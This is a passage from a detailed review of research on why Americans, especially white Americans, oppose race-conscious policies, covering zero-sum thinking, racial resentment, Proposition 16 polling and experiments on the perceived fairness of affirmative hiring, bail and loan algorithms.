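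This fits group position theory, but the experiment assigned only the wording of the question, not the feeling of loss. The longer question may have identified a different set of people, who already opposed redistribution for reasons the statistical controls did not capture. The study therefore cannot establish that telling white Americans they are losing to minorities would turn them against redistribution.

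People can also feel behind without being behind. PsyPost's *Trump support in 2024 linked to white Americans' perception of falling to the bottom of the racial hierarchy* reports Cooley's finding that white Americans who placed themselves last in society were more likely to oppose diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, whatever their income or education. Cooley had expected this feeling to be more common in the working class, but the people who had it were not those with the lowest incomes or the least education.

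### Zero-sum thinking and support for affirmative action

One might expect people who see life as a contest for fixed rewards to resist fairness policies. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, found the opposite in a survey of about 20,400 Americans, which they ran in seven waves between 2020 and 2023. They asked respondents how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with four statements:

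- When one ethnic group gets richer, other ethnic groups usually pay for it.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, citizens lose out.
- If one country makes more money from trade, the other makes less.
- If one income group becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of other groups.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (correlations ran from 0.29 to 0.57), which suggests that the separate opinions reflect a general outlook. Chinoy and colleagues measured this outlook with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that best captures the differences between people. The four weights were similar, so the resulting score is close to a simple average. It runs from 0 (least zero-sum) to 1 (most zero-sum).

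People with higher scores were more supportive of redistribution, universal health care and affirmative action for women and African Americans. They were also more supportive of immigration restrictions. Among racial groups, Black respondents had the highest average score and Asian Americans the lowest. Democrats scored somewhat higher than Republicans on average, though both parties had many members with high scores and many with low scores.

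Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern. White respondents at the top of the zero-sum index scored about 0.16 higher than otherwise similar white respondents at the bottom on an index of racial attitudes, which also runs from 0 to 1. Among Black respondents, the difference was about 0.09. The racial attitudes index includes awareness of racism as well as support for affirmative action. On gender, the link was also stronger among men (0.36) than among women (0.22).

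Part of the link may come from overlap between the questions, because one of the four zero-sum statements is about ethnic groups. Without that statement, the increases on the race index fell to about 0.10 for white respondents and 0.04 for Black respondents. The link was also no longer clearly stronger among white respondents than in other groups.

Chinoy and colleagues attribute these results to people's beliefs about who is losing. Someone who believes that white Americans became rich at Black Americans' expense can see affirmative action as repairing a harm, and may think it fair for a group that gained unfairly to give something up. By contrast, someone who thinks each group's wealth is its own achievement has less reason to ask one group to help another. On immigration, the supposed losers are American citizens, so the belief that one group gains at another's expense leads people to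 favour restrictions.

This account makes the survey compatible with research on reverse discrimination. Norton and Sommers studied ratings of racial bias, a narrower subject where white respondents could see their own group as the loser. Chinoy and colleagues acknowledge that other studies of specific conflicts found more zero-sum belief among white people and men than among Black people and women. A white American can reject the idea that wealth is zero-sum and still believe that less bias against Black people has meant more bias against white people. Similarly, Republicans in the survey were less zero-sum than Democrats about ethnicity, trade and income, but more zero-sum about non-citizens.

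The four statements leave some doubt about the explanation, however, because the one about ethnic groups does not specify which group is gaining. One respondent might agree because of wealth that white families built on slavery, and another because of preferences for Black applicants. Both would get the same score, though they would probably disagree about affirmative action. Researchers could distinguish these respondents by asking about each group's gains separately.

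Zero-sum thinking may partly reflect experience rather than just a reasoning error, though the evidence is correlational. Slavery enriched one group at another's expense, and Black respondents with enslaved ancestors scored higher on the index than other Black respondents. People whose families had moved up the income ladder over the generations scored lower. In international surveys, people who grew up during faster economic growth were also less likely to think that wealth comes at others' expense.

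Zero-sum thinking can also attract voters to very different politics. Democrats in the top quarter of the index were unusually likely to have voted for Trump in 2016. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that these voters liked how he set immigrants against Americans and China against the United States. Among Republicans, zero-sum thinking made no clear difference to support for Trump, perhaps because most would have voted for their party's candidate anyway.

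## Is opposition driven by perceived loss, prejudice or principle?

White opposition to race-conscious policies probably reflects perceived loss, prejudice and principle together, but researchers have not determined how much each contributes. White Americans tend to oppose a policy if they expect it to hurt white people. In one experiment, they were less willing to fund scholarships for Black students than for white students of the same class, which suggests prejudice. But many Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans also oppose the use of race in college admissions, and neither white self-interest nor prejudice against minorities easily explains their opposition.

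Scholars disagree about the motive. Lawrence Bobo and other group-interest theorists think white people resist policies that threaten their group's share of jobs, university places and other resources. The political scientists Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders blame *racial resentment*, the view that Black Americans don't try hard enough and receive favours they haven't earned. Two other political scientists, Paul Sniderman and Edward Carmines, argue that many white people object on principle to treating individuals differently because of race. All of them would expect white people to oppose a preference for Black applicants, so a poll that finds such opposition can't show which motive is behind it.

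### Concern for white people's chances

*Race, Ideology, and the Tea Party* notes that people's own financial interests only weakly predict their views on policy, while the perceived interests of their group seem to matter more. In Bobo's surveys, for example, people who believed that Black gains reduce white people's economic opportunities were more likely to oppose government help for Black people.

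*Concern for the In-Group and Opposition to Affirmative Action* (Lowery, Unzueta and colleagues, 2006) tested this with three experiments. In the first, 136 white participants rated four hiring policies. The mildest was advertising to minorities, and the strongest gave the job to any minority applicant who met the minimum qualifications, even if a white applicant was better qualified. They rated each policy's effect on each group from 1 (greatly harm) to 7 (greatly improve), with 4 meaning no effect, and their own support from 1 to 7.

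| Policy | White applicants' chances | Minority applicants' chances | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | 3.75 | 4.99 | 4.27 |
| Training in how to apply | 3.44 | 5.49 | 3.54 |
| Tie-break in favour of minorities | 2.61 | 5.37 | 2.71 |
| Job for any minority applicant who meets the minimum | 2.11 | 5.57 | 1.89 |

Support fell as the expected harm to white applicants rose. Participants more strongly supported policies they thought would help minorities, but only if they didn't expect white applicants to suffer.

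These ratings also fit the principled account, because the policies that disadvantage white applicants most also depart furthest from equal treatment. A better test would separate the two explanations, for instance by asking people to choose between removing the internship points in the interview example and using separate cut-offs, under which group A would lose fewer places. People who care mainly about losses should choose the cut-offs, while those who care mainly about equal treatment should choose to remove the points.

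The other two experiments kept the policy the same but varied the description of its result. Participants read about an invented consulting firm whose hiring had put Black applicants at an unfair disadvantage. The firm now encouraged more Black people to apply but did not consider race when choosing among applicants. Some participants read that the Black share of its staff had risen from 5.3% to 13.2%. Others read that the white share had fallen by the same amount, from 90.2% to 82.3%.

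Emphasising the white loss did not reduce average support in either experiment, although a simple group-interest account predicts that it would. It mattered only for participants who considered their race important to their identity. In the larger experiment, with 204 people, participants with a stronger white identity tended to be less supportive if they read about the white loss (a correlation of -0.28), but not if they read about the Black gain (0.05) or read that the white share had not changed (0.02).

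Lowery and colleagues conclude that white people can oppose a policy out of concern for their own group, without wanting to hold another group back. But they measured white identity instead of assigning it, so something else about the participants may explain the result. One experiment had only 57 participants, and in the other the contrast between a falling and an unchanged white share was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Hostility also played a part, since participants in the smaller experiment who felt colder towards Black people supported the policy less, even after the researchers accounted for white identity.

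Participants with a strong white identity who read about losses to white people also rated the policy as less fair, and these ratings accounted for much of their opposition. Someone protecting their group may therefore sincerely believe they are defending a principle, so asking people for their reasons won't establish what drives their opposition.

### Objections to unequal treatment

Sniderman and Carmines argued in *Reaching Beyond Race* (1997) that opposition is driven by principle. An Angry Bear blog post about the book, also titled *Reaching Beyond Race*, reports that white people broadly rejected affirmative action and that their opposition was only weakly related to what they said about Black people.

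People may hide their real views on race, however. Kahlenberg, in *Affirmative action should not be a black-and-white issue*, explains that Sniderman and Carmines wondered whether white liberals who supported affirmative action were giving the answer they thought was acceptable. They therefore used a list experiment, described in Stanford Magazine's *List Experiment* (2012). Interviewers read one group three items, such as petrol taxes and athletes' salaries, and asked how many, but not which, made them angry or upset. A second group heard the same list plus Black leaders asking for affirmative action. If the first group's average were 2.0 and the second's 2.4, about 40% of people would be upset by the added item, though nobody would have had to admit it.

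Sniderman and Carmines also found that merely mentioning affirmative action made white people's views of Black people considerably more negative. This complicates the idea that prejudice drives opposition, because dislike of the policy may cause some of the dislike of the group. A survey that finds both attitudes in the same people can't show which came first.

### What the resentment scale measures

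Kinder and Sanders trace racial resentment to the urban riots of the late 1960s and to the rhetoric of politicians such as George Wallace and Richard Nixon. They consider it a new form of prejudice that people express in the language of hard work and self-reliance. The short version of their scale asks how far people agree with four statements, which in paraphrase are:

- Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans rose despite prejudice, and Black people should do likewise without special favours.
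- Black people have received less than they deserve in recent years.
- Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder.
- Slavery and discrimination have made it difficult for Black people to escape the lower class.

Agreeing with the first and third statements raises the score, and agreeing with the second and fourth lowers it. High scorers are much more likely to oppose affirmative action.

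The link between the scale and views on policy may be partly circular, because a person who objects to "special favours" has almost stated a view on affirmative action already. Carmines, Sniderman and a colleague argued that the scale and opinions on racial policy measure the same underlying attitude. Roos, Hughes and Reichelmann tested this on five more samples in *A Puzzle of Racial Attitudes* (2019) and found that a model with two separate attitudes fitted the answers better. When other researchers removed the references to government help from the statements, the scale still strongly predicted views on policy, so circularity can't explain the whole link.

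It is harder to tell resentment from conservatism. A person who believes that anyone can succeed through hard work would agree with the third statement about any group, including their own. Kinder and a colleague tried to distinguish the two by controlling for a separate measure of individualism. Resentment still predicted opposition to policies for Black people, but not to general help for the poor. Feldman and Huddy (2005), in *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race-Conscious Programs*, were not convinced, because the measure of individualism was too unreliable for the control to fully remove the influence of that belief.

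### A scholarship for the top 15%

In an experiment, Feldman and Huddy asked 760 white residents of New York State about college scholarships for students in the top 15% of their school class, varying which students would receive them.

| Share in favour | White students | Race not mentioned | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 84% | just over 80% | 64% |
| Middle-class | 64% | 75% | 45% |
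| Class not mentioned | 61% | – | 66% |

Someone who objects to racial preferences on principle should dislike a scholarship for white students as much as one for Black students. Yet whether the scholarship was for poor or middle-class students, support was about 20 points higher when the recipients were white than when they were Black. Support was no lower for a scholarship reserved for poor white students than for one open to all poor students. Principle may explain why support fell 11 points when the middle-class scholarship was limited to white students, but support fell 30 points when it was limited to Black students.

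The racial gap disappeared when the question did not mention class. Feldman and Huddy suggest that respondents pictured middle-class white students and poor Black ones. Some respondents may also have assumed that Black students already had other scholarships, which would be a reason other than prejudice to favour white students.

Resentment had different effects on liberals and conservatives. Among liberals, the estimated chance of supporting a scholarship for Black students fell from over 90% at the lowest level of resentment to almost 10% at the highest, while support for a scholarship for white students barely changed. More resentful conservatives were more likely to oppose scholarships for both Black and white students. Conservatives also favoured white students over Black students, but resentment did not explain this preference.

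Feldman and Huddy conclude that the scale measures prejudice among liberals but not reliably among conservatives. They could not show that it measures conservative principles either, because it was no more closely related to individualism among conservatives than among liberals. The comparison used about 170 liberals and 170 conservatives, divided among four versions of the question, so its details are uncertain.

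Later tests also raise doubts about the scale. Peyton and Huber (2021), in *Racial resentment, prejudice, and discrimination*, had people play a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. White players discriminated against Black players. Explicit prejudice, the belief that Black people are inferior as a group, explained which white players did so, but resentment did not. Explicit prejudice was also widespread, and it differed much less by party than resentment did.

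*Disfavor or Favor?* (Agadjanian, Carey and colleagues, 2023) compared people's choices with racial indifference and found that the racial resentment scale captured favouring Black people substantially more than disfavouring them. If the same is true of policy, resentment may predict opinions on affirmative action largely because low scorers want to help Black people, and high scorers need not be hostile. Researchers remain divided, however. A 2013 study by DeSante, quoted in the paper's online appendix, attributed the scale's effects more to racial animus than to principled conservatism.

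A link between resentment and opposition is therefore weak evidence of prejudice, particularly among conservatives. The scholarship experiment is better evidence, because it found unequal treatment without relying on the scale.

### Black, Hispanic and Asian opponents

In polls, most Hispanic and Asian Americans and nearly half of Black Americans have opposed the use of race in college admissions. In a Washington Post-Schar School poll from October 2022, before the Supreme Court's ruling, 66% of white, 65% of Asian and 60% of Hispanic Americans supported a ban (Black Enterprise, *Poll*), as did 47% of Black Americans (Sabes, *Majority of Americans support banning the consideration of race during college admissions*). In a later Gallup survey, 68% of Hispanic, 63% of Asian and almost half of Black respondents called the ruling "mostly a good thing", according to *Two Thirds of Voters Support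 Supreme Court Rollback on Race Preferences* by Unleash Prosperity, an advocacy group that favours the ruling.

Poll answers depend heavily on the question. In a May 2023 poll reported by Fortune (2023), most Americans would have let colleges consider race, but only 13% thought race should be very or extremely important. Inside Higher Ed notes that in the Post-Schar poll, every racial group also thought programmes to increase campus diversity were good. Many people seem to want more diverse universities but dislike racial preferences as a way to get them.

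Party matters at least as much as race. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of white Republicans and 55% of Hispanic Republicans disapproved of considering race in admissions. Among Democrats, 59% of white people approved, compared with 50% of Black people and 48% each of Hispanic and Asian people. Black and white Democrats were equally likely to disapprove (26%), but more Black Democrats were unsure.

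Group interest explains some of this pattern. Asian American applicants lost more places to Harvard's preferences than white applicants did, by Arcidiacono's estimate. Pew Research Center's *Perceived impacts of factoring race and ethnicity into college admissions* (2023) found that 53% of Asian adults thought considering race made admissions less fair, while 18% thought it made them fairer. But the preferences roughly doubled the number of Hispanic students Harvard admitted, and most Hispanic Americans still supported a ban. White Democrats, whose group lost places, were also more likely to approve of considering race than Black Democrats, whose group gained them. A group-interest theorist could reply that people act on perceived interests, and that many Hispanic Americans may not see themselves as beneficiaries.

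Prejudice against Black people is not limited to white people, so it could account for some Hispanic and Asian opposition. It does not explain well why some Black Americans supported a ban. The principled account fits these polls best, because it allows for opponents in every group. But people can give the same answer for different reasons, so the principles of Black opponents are not evidence of white opponents' motives.

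### The vote on Proposition 16

In November 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 16, which would have ended the state's 1996 ban on considering race or sex in public employment, education and contracting. It failed by about 57% to 43%. Brown and colleagues had used invented policies in their experiments, but they also surveyed voters about this real one. They recruited 411 white and 410 Asian registered voters online in mid-October and questioned 648 of them again in the last week before the election. The sample was 65.9% liberal.

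Participants read the official ballot summary and rated how the measure would affect "non-underrepresented people's" chances of public jobs, university places and contracts, with white and Asian people given as examples. The average rating was -0.26 on a scale from -3 to +3, meaning that participants expected slight harm. Brown and colleagues don't call this a misperception, because they could not say what the measure's true effect would be. The evidence from selective universities suggests that some white and Asian applicants would have lost places.

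With other attitudes taken into account, each additional point of expected harm went with 0.50 points less support on a scale from 1 to 7. A point of explicit prejudice went with a difference of 0.26, and a point of political orientation with 0.21. Points on different scales are not equivalent, but that doesn't explain the ranking. A one-standard-deviation difference in perceived harm (1.36 points) went with a difference of about 0.68 points in support. A one-standard-deviation difference in political orientation would go with less than that, even if half the sample had chosen each end of its seven-point scale.

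But this comparison of motives was uneven. The harm question was about Proposition 16, while the others were about general attitudes, and a question about a policy will usually predict opinions of that policy better. Prejudice was measured by a single question about how favourably people viewed minorities, which few liberals would answer with open hostility. Whatever ideology explained was also divided among several overlapping measures.

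Most importantly, the survey included no question about whether people objected to the government using race at all. A voter might hold that principle and also realise that some white and Asian applicants would lose places if the ban were lifted. In these data, that voter would look like someone motivated by loss.

General zero-sum beliefs went with *more* support for Proposition 16 (0.18), which agrees with the large survey by Chinoy and colleagues.

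### What an odds ratio of 1.93 means

In a model without the other attitudes, each additional point of perceived harm multiplied the odds of a no vote by 1.93. Brown and colleagues write that this made a participant "93.4% more likely" to vote no, which confuses odds with probability. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a voter with an 80% chance of voting no has odds of 4. Multiplying those odds by 1.93 gives 7.72, which raises the probability from 80% to 89%.

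| Chance of a no vote | After one more point of perceived harm | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 63% |
| 50% | 66% | 32% |
| 80% | 89% | 11% |

If the voter in the last row were 93% more likely to vote no, the probability would be about 154%, which is impossible. The percentage increase in odds is close to the percentage increase in probability only for rare events, and a no vote on Proposition 16 was common. A one-point increase in perceived harm was still associated with a substantial difference in the probability of voting no, up to about 16 percentage points.

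### Did expecting harm turn voters against it?

Voters may have opposed Proposition 16 because they expected it to harm them, or they may have said they expected harm because they already opposed it. Brown's debate experiment makes the second explanation plausible, since people who had to argue for the status quo rated equality policies as more harmful. Campaign advertising could also have caused both the opposition and the expectation of harm.

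The second survey helps somewhat. Participants who saw more harm in late October than they had two weeks earlier also became less supportive, by 0.30 points for each one-point rise in perceived harm. This compares each person with their own earlier answers, so lasting differences between people, such as upbringing or a settled ideology, can't directly produce the result. The drop is about half the 0.62 points that Brown and colleagues found when they compared different people without controls. Lasting differences may therefore explain much of the original link, though random error in the answers also tends to shrink estimates based on change.

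The two surveys can't show which opinion changed first. A voter who turned against the measure on 20 October and then began to see more harm in it would produce the same data as one who changed in the opposite order. Brown and colleagues could have tested whether harm ratings in the first survey predicted later changes in support, and whether early support predicted later changes in harm ratings. Their published analysis only relates changes in support to changes in harm ratings over the same period. Even that test could not rule out the possibility that an advertisement changed both opinions, one sooner than the other.

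About 85% of people kept the same voting preference, while 59 switched from yes to no and 40 from no to yes. People who saw more harm were more likely to switch to no, but seeing less harm had no statistically clear link with switching to yes. Because only 40 people switched to yes, this is weak evidence that perceived harm is linked to switching in only one direction.

On these figures, perceived harm would explain little of Proposition 16's defeat, even if the link were entirely causal. Moving the average rating from -0.26 to 0 would raise average support by about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. It would raise an undecided voter's chance of voting yes from 50% to about 54%, but the measure needed a swing of more than seven percentage points to pass. California's actual voters were less liberal than the sample and may have expected more harm. If so, the effect on the result would have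 been larger.

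## How do people judge algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups?

Americans on average think an algorithm that favours disadvantaged groups is less fair than one that treats similar people alike. Liberals and racial minorities seem to think so too, although in some settings they like the first kind more than conservatives and white people do. The evidence comes from online experiments with invented algorithms, and people might react differently if a real algorithm turned them down.

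### Four algorithms for hiring and bail

Lima and colleagues ran two experiments with US residents. In the first, 598 people read about an algorithm that recommended which job applicants a company should interview. In the second, 595 people read about one that recommended which defendants a court should release on bail before trial. Both algorithms had learned from past human decisions.

Each participant read about one of four algorithms. Among similar people, an affirmative algorithm favoured those from historically marginalised groups, and a discriminatory algorithm favoured those from historically privileged groups. A third algorithm was group-independent, and the description of the fourth did not mention groups. Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it, each on a seven-point scale. The table compares the average ratings of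 the first three algorithms with those of the fourth.

| Algorithm | Hiring: fairness | Hiring: support | Bail: fairness | Bail: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-independent | +0.67 | +0.59 | +1.14 | +0.81 |
| Affirmative | -0.55 | -0.34 | -0.85 | -0.90 |
| Discriminatory | -1.44 | -1.43 | -1.09 | -1.27 |

In hiring, participants rated the affirmative algorithm about 1.2 points less fair than the group-independent one and 0.9 points fairer than the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, they rated the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms about equally badly on all four measures.

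The affirmative algorithm did worse in bail than in hiring, which competition for places can't easily explain. Releasing one defendant does not keep another in jail, whereas an interview for one applicant may mean no interview for another, so if people objected only to losses, the algorithm should have done better in bail. Participants may have objected to unequal treatment regardless of who gained or lost. They may also have worried that a released defendant would commit a crime, a risk that has no equivalent in hiring.

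The wording probably hurt the affirmative algorithm as well. Participants read that it "was found to be prioritizing" certain groups, which sounds like a fault an auditor discovered rather than a policy somebody chose. It had also learned from past decisions, which many participants would expect to favour privileged groups, so an algorithm that did the reverse may have seemed unreliable. The group-independent algorithm was "treating members of all demographic groups equally", which is close to praise, and participants were not told that such an algorithm can still produce a gap in results between groups.

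### Politics in hiring, race in bail

Participants' politics and race made no clear difference to how they rated the group-independent algorithm. In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, but did not clearly rate it as fairer or more objective. White participants and others gave it similar ratings. In the bail experiment, white participants rated the affirmative algorithm 0.8 to 1.1 points lower than other participants on all four measures, while differences by politics were not statistically significant. Men's ratings of the affirmative algorithm did not clearly differ from other participants' ratings in either experiment, apart from a borderline result on objectivity in the bail experiment.

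Respondents' race made a difference to how they judged the affirmative bail algorithm, but no clear difference to how they judged the hiring one. Simple group interest would not predict this pattern, because white applicants could lose interviews to an affirmative hiring algorithm, while no white defendant would lose anything directly in the bail case. Lima and colleagues suggest that race is more prominent in American debates about criminal justice than in debates about hiring, which also concern sex and sexual orientation.

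These divisions are small. People's ratings depended far more on which algorithm they read about than on how their politics (in hiring) or race (in bail) affected their view of it. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after accounting for the other factors, was between 0.14 and 0.24 for the type of algorithm. It was 0.02 to 0.03 for how the effect of algorithm type varied with politics or race.

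The contrast between hiring and bail may also be partly due to chance. Lima and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.04, so either experiment could have missed effects as small as the ones the other found. In the bail experiment, political differences in trust (p = 0.06) and objectivity (p = 0.07) narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers analysed the two experiments separately and did not test whether race mattered more in one than in the other. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), an older study of bail, examined which facts about a defendant people think an algorithm may fairly use. More conservative participants were more accepting of their use, but the study found no clear role for race or gender.

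The abstract of the 2025 paper describes a broader and sharper split, in which liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms as positively as group-independent ones, while conservatives and white people rated them as negatively as discriminatory ones. The abstract does not mention that the political split comes from hiring and the racial split from bail.

The published figures support the claim about conservatives and white people, but not the claim about liberals and minorities. The next table shows approximately how people at either end of the five-point political scale compared the algorithms in the hiring experiment. These estimates come from the average ratings and the estimated change in ratings with each step along the scale, and assume that ratings change evenly along it.

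| Rating of the affirmative hiring algorithm | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, compared with the discriminatory algorithm | -0.2 | +1.5 |
| Fairness, compared with the group-independent algorithm | -1.3 | -1.2 |
| Support, compared with the discriminatory algorithm | -0.3 | +1.9 |
| Support, compared with the group-independent algorithm | -1.3 | -0.7 |

Conservatives saw little difference in fairness between favouring marginalised groups and favouring privileged ones, while liberals saw a large difference. But liberals still rated the affirmative algorithm, which favours marginalised groups, more than a point less fair than the group-independent one, almost the same gap as among conservatives. By a similar calculation for bail, participants who were not white rated the affirmative algorithm about 1.4 points less fair than the group-independent one, and white participants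 rated it about 2.3 points less fair.

Liberals and minorities therefore seem to consider an affirmative algorithm much better than a discriminatory one, but worse than equal treatment. Similarly, in the polls on college admissions, many people who wanted more diverse universities still disliked racial preferences.

### Disagreement about who is marginalised

Lima and colleagues attribute the divisions to different beliefs about who is marginalised. They draw on Kurt Gray and Samuel Pratt's psychological theory that people judge an act wrong when they see someone harming a vulnerable victim. On this view, people who think Black defendants are especially vulnerable will see an affirmative algorithm as protection, while people who think everybody is about equally vulnerable will see it as another case of discrimination.

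To test this, the researchers asked participants to write down which groups they considered historically marginalised in their country. One researcher then sorted the answers into categories.

| Groups named as marginalised | Hiring experiment | Bail experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Racial and ethnic groups | 79% | 84% |
| Women or men | 31% | 15% |
| People on low incomes | 10% | 21% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 15% | 10% |

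More liberal participants were more likely to name racial groups, women or men, and LGBTQ+ people. White participants were less likely than others to name racial groups for bail, but not for hiring. These differences match the divisions over the affirmative algorithm fairly well, since politics was associated with both beliefs and ratings for hiring, and race was associated with both for bail.

The match is only indirect evidence. The published analysis relates politics and race to the groups people named and, separately, to their ratings of the algorithms. It does not test whether people who named more groups also liked the affirmative algorithm more. Participants also named the groups after reading about the algorithm, so their reaction to it may have influenced their lists.

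Beliefs about marginalisation can't explain most of the dislike, either. In the bail experiment, 84% of participants named racial or ethnic groups as marginalised, yet on average they rated the affirmative algorithm about as badly as the discriminatory one. Many evidently accepted that some groups had suffered discrimination but still did not want an algorithm to favour them. The objection to unequal treatment that Sniderman and Carmines described would explain this.

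### What unnamed groups leave open

The descriptions referred only to "historically marginalized" and "historically privileged" groups. Lima and colleagues left the groups unnamed so that participants would supply their own and nobody would react defensively to reading that their race or sex was privileged. Participants may therefore have rated different policies. One might have pictured an algorithm that favours Black applicants, and another might have pictured one that favours women or disabled people. Earlier research found that support for affirmative action depended on which of these groups it favoured.

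The results can't show how white people would judge an algorithm that openly favours Black applicants over white ones, or how men would judge one that favours women. They also can't show how many participants thought of white people or men as the victims of discrimination. The researchers counted mentions of women and of men in a single category, so the counts don't distinguish answers that named men as marginalised from answers that named women.

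It is also hard to perceive a loss when the groups are unnamed. A white man who reads about Black applicants and a fixed number of interviews can see that people like him might miss out. If he reads about "marginalized groups", he may not think about his own chances. The descriptions also left out how many places there were and who would otherwise have got them, so they provide little evidence about the perceived losses that Brown and colleagues measured.

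### Telling people about past discrimination

Supporters of affirmative algorithms argue that a neutral algorithm in an unjust society will preserve the injustice. Someone who doesn't know about the injustice has no reason to accept this argument, so telling people about it might win them over. Lima and colleagues tested this by giving a third of participants two paragraphs about discrimination in hiring or bail before they read about the algorithm. Another third rated how fair such decisions are in the United States without reading the paragraphs, and the rest did neither.

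Reading the paragraphs had no clear effect on how participants rated any algorithm. In the bail experiment, participants took in the message, because those who read it thought American bail decisions were about half a point less fair than those who had only answered the question. But they did not become more favourable to an algorithm that would counteract the unfairness. In the hiring experiment, the paragraphs barely changed opinions of hiring itself. The researchers recruited the people who read the paragraphs a week after the others, so the comparison between the two groups was not fully random.

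An earlier experiment by the same team had a more complicated result. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told 716 Americans about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified white applicants. About half of the participants first read two paragraphs on how companies had refused to hire Black applicants and favoured white ones.

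The paragraphs again made no difference on average, because white participants and the others responded in opposite ways. On a scale from -3 to +3, white participants' agreement that the algorithm's scores were fair fell from about -1.3 to -1.6, while the other participants' agreement rose from about -1.6 to -1.2. The paragraphs also made white participants more inclined than the others to want the company to change the algorithm or stop using it.

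When white participants read about their group's past advantage, they did not defend an algorithm that favoured white people. This counts against the idea that such information mainly makes advantaged people defensive, although these participants' opinions changed only slightly and, on most measures, the change could be due to chance. To explain the other participants' more surprising reaction, Lima and colleagues suggest that reading about biased employers may have made even a biased algorithm seem objective by comparison.

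The two papers are compatible. The earlier experiment described only an algorithm that harmed Black applicants, and people can condemn such an algorithm without wanting one that favours Black applicants. It also named the groups. The later paper does not report whether the paragraphs affected white participants differently from others, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out there too.

The earlier experiment also tested a technical explanation, telling some participants that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions and others also that it would repeat any bias in those decisions. The explanations made people more aware that algorithms can perpetuate bias, but had no overall effect on how fair they thought this one was. However, White participants who read about repeated bias were more critical than others on two of the four measures, trust and the fairness of the scores.

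### Does self-interest colour the judgement?

People might approve of a biased algorithm if the bias helps them. Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, tested this in two experiments on bank loans, with 594 and 399 participants. Some read about an algorithm that gave similar shares of men (8.3%) and women (8.4%) a loan they could not repay. Others read about one that favoured men, giving such loans to 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women in the first experiment, and 12.8% and 4.2% in the second. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the algorithm disadvantaged certain groups.

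| Algorithm | Men's rating | Women's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, experiment 1 | 4.49 | 5.00 |
| Favours men, experiment 1 | 5.20 | 5.06 |
| Unbiased, experiment 2 | 4.20 | 4.65 |
| Favours men, experiment 2 | 5.24 | 5.28 |

Utz predicted that men would see less discrimination than women would in the algorithm that favoured men, but men and women rated it almost identically. Women did, however, rate the unbiased algorithm as more discriminatory than men did. The hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues gives weak evidence of the same difference. Men rated the group-independent algorithm 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than other participants did, but the overall test for gender was not significant, and the bail experiment showed no similar difference. Some women may doubt that an algorithm is as neutral as described.

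To look for a subtler kind of self-interest, Utz also asked whether it was acceptable for the algorithm to make loan decisions. Men in the first experiment recognised the bias in their favour but found the algorithm about as acceptable as the unbiased one. But the women's answers did not clearly change either. In the second experiment, men who had understood the figures rated the algorithm that favoured them clearly less acceptable than the unbiased one (3.29 against 3.93), which is the opposite of a self-serving judgement.

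Many participants misread the error rates. In the first experiment, only 47% of those who read about the algorithm that favoured men could say afterwards whom it favoured, and 29% thought it favoured women. The larger gap in the second experiment raised the share of correct answers to 77%. Some of the confusion is understandable, since a loan may not benefit a person who can't repay it. Designers who publish such rates to show that an algorithm is fair should not assume that the public will understand them.

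Self-interest matters more when people know their own result. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) told online workers that an algorithm had either passed or failed them for a sought-after qualification. According to Utz, people thought an algorithm was fairer if it gave them a good result, and less fair if its error rates differed between groups. People may likewise resent a fairness policy more if they have just missed out.

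White people do not always resent being worse off than someone of another race, though. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of another race who resembled them in sex, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which an automated system treated one of the two worse, for example by charging a higher interest rate. Half the participants read scenarios in which the friend was treated worse, and the other half read scenarios in which they themselves were.

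Participants of colour thought the outcome was less fair, and trusted the system less, when they lost out than when the friend did. White participants thought the outcome was about equally fair either way. When they lost out, they trusted the system slightly more and were less inclined to call the outcome questionable (4.7 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale). They also thought this result was less likely to happen in everyday life.

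White Americans in this experiment apparently did not readily suspect discrimination against themselves. But the scenarios gave no reason for the difference in treatment, so a white participant who got a worse interest rate may have attributed it to chance. An employer that announces an affirmative algorithm gives people a reason for such a difference, much as the companies' diversity programmes did in the experiments by Kaiser and colleagues.

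### Thresholds, repairs and standards of fairness

There appears to be no published experiment in which people chose between removing a faulty input and setting separate thresholds for two groups. Researchers have more often asked people which standard of fairness an algorithm should meet, which is a less direct test because the same standard can require different corrections.

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) showed 109 science and technology students in Zurich the results of an invented algorithm that assigned job coaching to 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black ones. The students chose which of four comparisons between the groups was the best test of the algorithm's fairness. Half of them chose without guidance, while the others first answered questions about who benefits from coaching and who deserves it.

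| Standard | Result for white and Black job seekers | Chosen without guidance | Chosen with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate predictions | 77% and 72% | 19 | 6 |
| Equal shares of those whom coaching would help | 78% and 69% | 17 | 31 |
| Equal shares of all job seekers | 88% and 67% | 14 | 8 |
| Equal shares who get coaching and then find work | 69% and 46% | 4 | 10 |

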